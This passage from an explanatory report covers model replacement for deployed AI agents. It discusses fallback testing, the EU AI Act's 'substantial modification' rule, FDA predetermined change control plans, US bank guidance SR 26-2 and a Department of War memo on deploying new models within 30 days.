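8. **Begin the full tests.** The replacement goes through the gate if it hasn't already passed. The company also looks for a new second model, because it has just used up its spare.
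9. **Treat the old model's return as a new release.** The service may have changed, as Claude Fable 5's did when it came back with a new safety classifier. The company reruns the tests before switching back.

A short safety test can help the company decide how much authority to give a substitute reviewer. If the substitute rejects all 59 forged invoices in a test, the company can be 95% confident that the substitute would approve fewer than 5% of similar forgeries. That is enough to rule out a very bad reviewer, but the substitute would still need human checks.

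The temporary arrangement may have to last for weeks. The June 2026 suspension covered about 12 working days, in which the invoice company would receive 2,400 invoices. Releasing that many drafts by hand would take 200 hours. The company can test its plan by suspending the planner for an hour on a quiet day and recording how long the switch takes, which keys fail and how many invoices a person can process.

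## What do laws and regulators require when the model changes?

A deployer that replaces its agent's model may have to satisfy a regulator as well as its own evaluation gate. The invoice agent would probably avoid the strictest European rules, because paying suppliers isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses. The list does include ranking job applicants. Suppose a software vendor sells retailers an agent that reads applications and ranks the candidates, and the vendor wants to move it to a newer model.

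Four sets of rules treat a change like this very differently in the systems they govern.

| Rules | Does a new model need a fresh assessment? | Who has to notice the change? | Can a company get approval in advance? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, if it is a "substantial modification" | Mainly the company that supplies the system | Yes, for changes planned in the first assessment | Binding law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
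| US medical device rules | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer | Yes, through a change control plan | Binding law, with guidance on what to put in a plan |
| US bank guidance | The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI | The bank | No procedure | Guidance |
| US Department of War memo | The memo sets no such rule | The memo names nobody | No procedure | An order inside the department, which reaches vendors through contracts |

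### When a new model makes a new system

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689; European Union, 2024) requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. This is a documented check that the system meets rules on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those rules or alters the system's intended purpose.

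The definition doesn't mention models or versions. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a case much like the vendor's, in which an update to a hiring tool brings in a newer model and significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Schnurr thinks the update's status under the definition depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such a change, and he wants the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to clarify this. *Recital 128* (European Union, 2024), in the Act's introductory text, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that can make a system count as new. A new model could easily change a hiring agent's decisions more than a new operating system would.

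The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product rules, gives a more practical test. In Schnurr's summary, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so requires new protective measures. A software update can count as maintenance if it doesn't affect compliance.

The vendor can't apply this test without running the new model. Suppose the old model shortlisted 20% of men and 20% of women, and the new one shortlists 23% of men and 17% of women. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the overall rate is still 20%, but the risk of discrimination has risen. The vendor therefore needs to run the new model before release, even if the results show that no new assessment is necessary.

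A new assessment might be less of a burden than it sounds, because the hiring vendor would do it itself and its evaluation gate would supply much of the evidence. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, biometric systems are currently the only ones on the high-risk list that can involve an outside assessor. The Blue Guide also lets a company skip tests of anything the change doesn't affect. But a new model affects most results about an agent's behaviour, so the vendor could skip few of its tests.

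### Planning for the next model

The vendor may be able to avoid repeated assessments by planning for new models in the first assessment. For example, it could document that it expects to replace the model twice a year, and set the tests and limits each new model has to meet.

It is unclear which changes such a plan can cover. Article 43(4) of the Act protects changes the company determined in advance, but only for systems that continue to learn after release. A new snapshot replaces the old model, so the vendor would probably have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition. Schnurr leaves open whether a sufficiently broad first assessment could cover a swap. A narrower plan looks safer. The vendor could test two named models in the first assessment and record when it would switch between them, which would also prepare it for a sudden suspension like Claude Fable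 5's.

Schnurr argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the rules on substantial modification, because companies might otherwise avoid improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes his paper, and they would benefit from that reading, though the publisher states that they bear no responsibility for the content. As a safeguard, he also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates amount to a substantial one. The hiring vendor would need a similar check, because small losses that each pass its gate can add up.

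### How a customer can become responsible

The AI Act uses "provider" for the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. In the hiring example, the vendor is the system provider, and the retailer that uses the agent is the deployer.

The retailer can become the system provider by changing the agent, for example by using a settings page to choose a model that the vendor never assessed. If the change is a substantial modification, the retailer takes on the provider's legal duties, including the new assessment. A company also becomes a system provider if it builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose assistant, because it has given the assistant a high-risk purpose. Schnurr finds the case less clear when staff who rank candidates by hand use an ordinary assistant to summarise and compare CVs.

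Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies should tell one another about modifications. A third party that modifies a system doesn't appear to have a direct duty to inform the original provider. If the vendor's agent calls a model through an alias, and the alias starts pointing to a different model, the agent might stop meeting the rules before the vendor knows about the change.

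The Act requires a written agreement between the company behind a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. It must cover the information, technical access and other help needed for compliance, so the company can use it to secure notice of model changes. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this duty.

When a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to help with the new assessment, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use. Schnurr thinks it's uncertain whether a provider that ruled out this use would still have to help as the supplier of a component.

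### The dates, and an incentive to keep the old model

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law regulates, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, the hiring vendor can replace its model without a new assessment under these rules.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A recital in the original Act treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if nobody changes them.

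If a model swap counts as a significant change, the exemption won't last long for an agent that uses a hosted model. A vendor that launches in November 2027 would lose it as soon as the model's provider retires the snapshot and forces a replacement. The vendor would therefore have a reason to keep an old model as long as possible, even if a newer one discriminated less. It could also choose an open-weight model, which no provider can retire.

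### Change plans for medical devices

US law has a more explicit way to approve future changes to medical devices. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one.

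In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends three parts for AI software. The examples below are for a hypothetical program that flags urgent chest scans.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, in enough detail to test it | Retrain the model on scans from newer machines |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update | Release only if the new version finds at least 95% of urgent cases in 2,000 unseen scans |
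| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Better results on new machines, but possible losses on old ones |

The guidance isn't binding, but the authorised plan limits what the manufacturer may change without going back to the FDA. A change that falls outside the plan, or fails the plan's tests, usually needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

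This approach suits a manufacturer that retrains its own model by a known method. It suits a hosted language model less well, because the manufacturer can't describe a successor that another company hasn't built. A plan to adopt "any later model that passes our tests" would probably be too vague, since the FDA recommends specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The plan also doesn't protect against a change the manufacturer doesn't know about, so it would still need to pin the model or hold the weights itself.

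Even a well-planned change to one system can disrupt another that depends on its output. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and a second uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds after the operation. The first system's maker recalibrates it under a change plan declared in advance, and its accuracy improves for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores outside the range its maker tested, so its alarms may get worse although nobody has changed it. The plan covered the first system correctly, but neither maker had assessed the two systems together. Agents with several roles have the same problem when a new extractor feeds an old planner.

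### Bank guidance that leaves out agents

On April 17, 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued it to national banks through a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The revised guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because, the OCC explains, such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

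SR 26-2 therefore gives no rule for a bank that replaces the language model in a lending agent, but the bank still has to manage the risk. The footnote leaves the choice of controls to the bank's own risk management, and Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, concludes that the regulators' general expectations still apply. The regulators also plan to request information about banks' use of AI. On July 9, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, still described that request as planned.

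SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, even for the statistical models it covers. The regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. Validation generally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validating it if the bank tells the people affected about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as restricting the model's use. The guidance doesn't specify when a new version counts as a new model. The timing of validation depends on several factors, including how often and how much the model changes.

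The section on vendor models would be useful to a bank that buys an agent, even though it doesn't formally apply. It acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data and methods, but still advises the bank to validate the product, or have someone else do it, and to monitor its results. It doesn't mention vendors giving notice of changes, so banks that want notice have to negotiate it, as FINOS's voluntary controls recommend.

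The exclusion is hard to apply when one system contains both kinds of model. For example, a lending agent might use a language model to read payslips and pass the income to a statistical model that estimates the risk of default. SR 26-2 covers the statistical model and describes tests that include checks on input quality. If a new language model counts one-off bonuses as salary, the statistical model will underestimate the risk. A bank that follows the guidance for the statistical model therefore has good reason to test the language model too.

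### Thirty days to deploy the newest model

The US Department of War wants to change models quickly. In its AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, it directed its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange vendor deliveries so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, also describes this as an express directive.

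The memo requires the office to make deployment within 30 days possible, but it doesn't require every system to switch in that time. It also makes such deployment a primary criterion for buying models, so a vendor that can't meet the deadline may lose the contract. By comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

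The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". It creates a monthly board that can waive non-statutory requirements, and asks officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It offers no evidence for that comparison. The argument for speed is that AI improves quickly and an adversary may adopt the better model first. A fast update is probably reasonable for a model that drafts routine documents for a person to check. But the memo also includes plans for agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a rare regression could cause deaths that restoring the old model can't undo.

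Thirty days, or about 21 working days, leaves time for some tests. GitLab aims to validate a model from a new supplier in 15 working days. A department that had written its test cases in advance could run them and still have about a week for a limited trial. It would have little time to study rare failures, and every agent that uses the model needs its own tests.

A new release can also change during the 30 days. A 30-day deadline for Claude Fable 5 would have fallen on July 9, eight days after the model returned from suspension with a new safety classifier. The memo doesn't cover such a case. A safer policy would start the 30 days when a stable version is available and let programme leaders delay a model that fails their tests.

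The EU's AI Act does not provide an alternative regulatory approach for armed forces, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### One new model for several customers

Suppose the hiring vendor has three customers in 2028: a German retailer, a US bank and the Department of War, which uses the agent to recruit civilian staff. A better model comes out on March 1.

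For the retailer, the vendor tests the model and decides whether the change is a substantial modification. If it is, the vendor completes a new conformity assessment before release. The bank has no model-specific federal guidance, so it relies on its own policies and the contract. The department may expect the model by March 31. Medical device rules don't apply to hiring, but if the vendor also sold an agent that ranked patients by urgency, the same swap could require a submission to the FDA.

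The vendor may therefore have to run two models side by side for weeks, with a separate registry entry for each customer. If it released the new model to all its customers at the department's pace, it could put an unassessed system on the EU market.

Whether the European rules are workable depends largely on how often the vendor changes models. A vendor that followed the six-week half-life on Vercel's gateway would make about nine changes a year. At 15 working days of tests each, validation would take 135 of roughly 250 working days. With two changes a year, it would take 30 days, and the rules look workable, especially if the first assessment can cover planned replacements. They are a poor fit for an agent whose router picks up new models every few weeks, unless each model has to pass its tests before the router can use it.

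None of these rules guarantees that the vendor will get enough notice before a model it relies on changes or disappears. A promise on a provider's documentation page may not help, since the provider might be able to edit the page. The vendor needs a contract that requires notice and keeps the old snapshot available throughout the notice period. If its tests take 15 working days and the legal file takes another 10, the notice period has to be at least five weeks, and longer if the first candidate replacement might fail.
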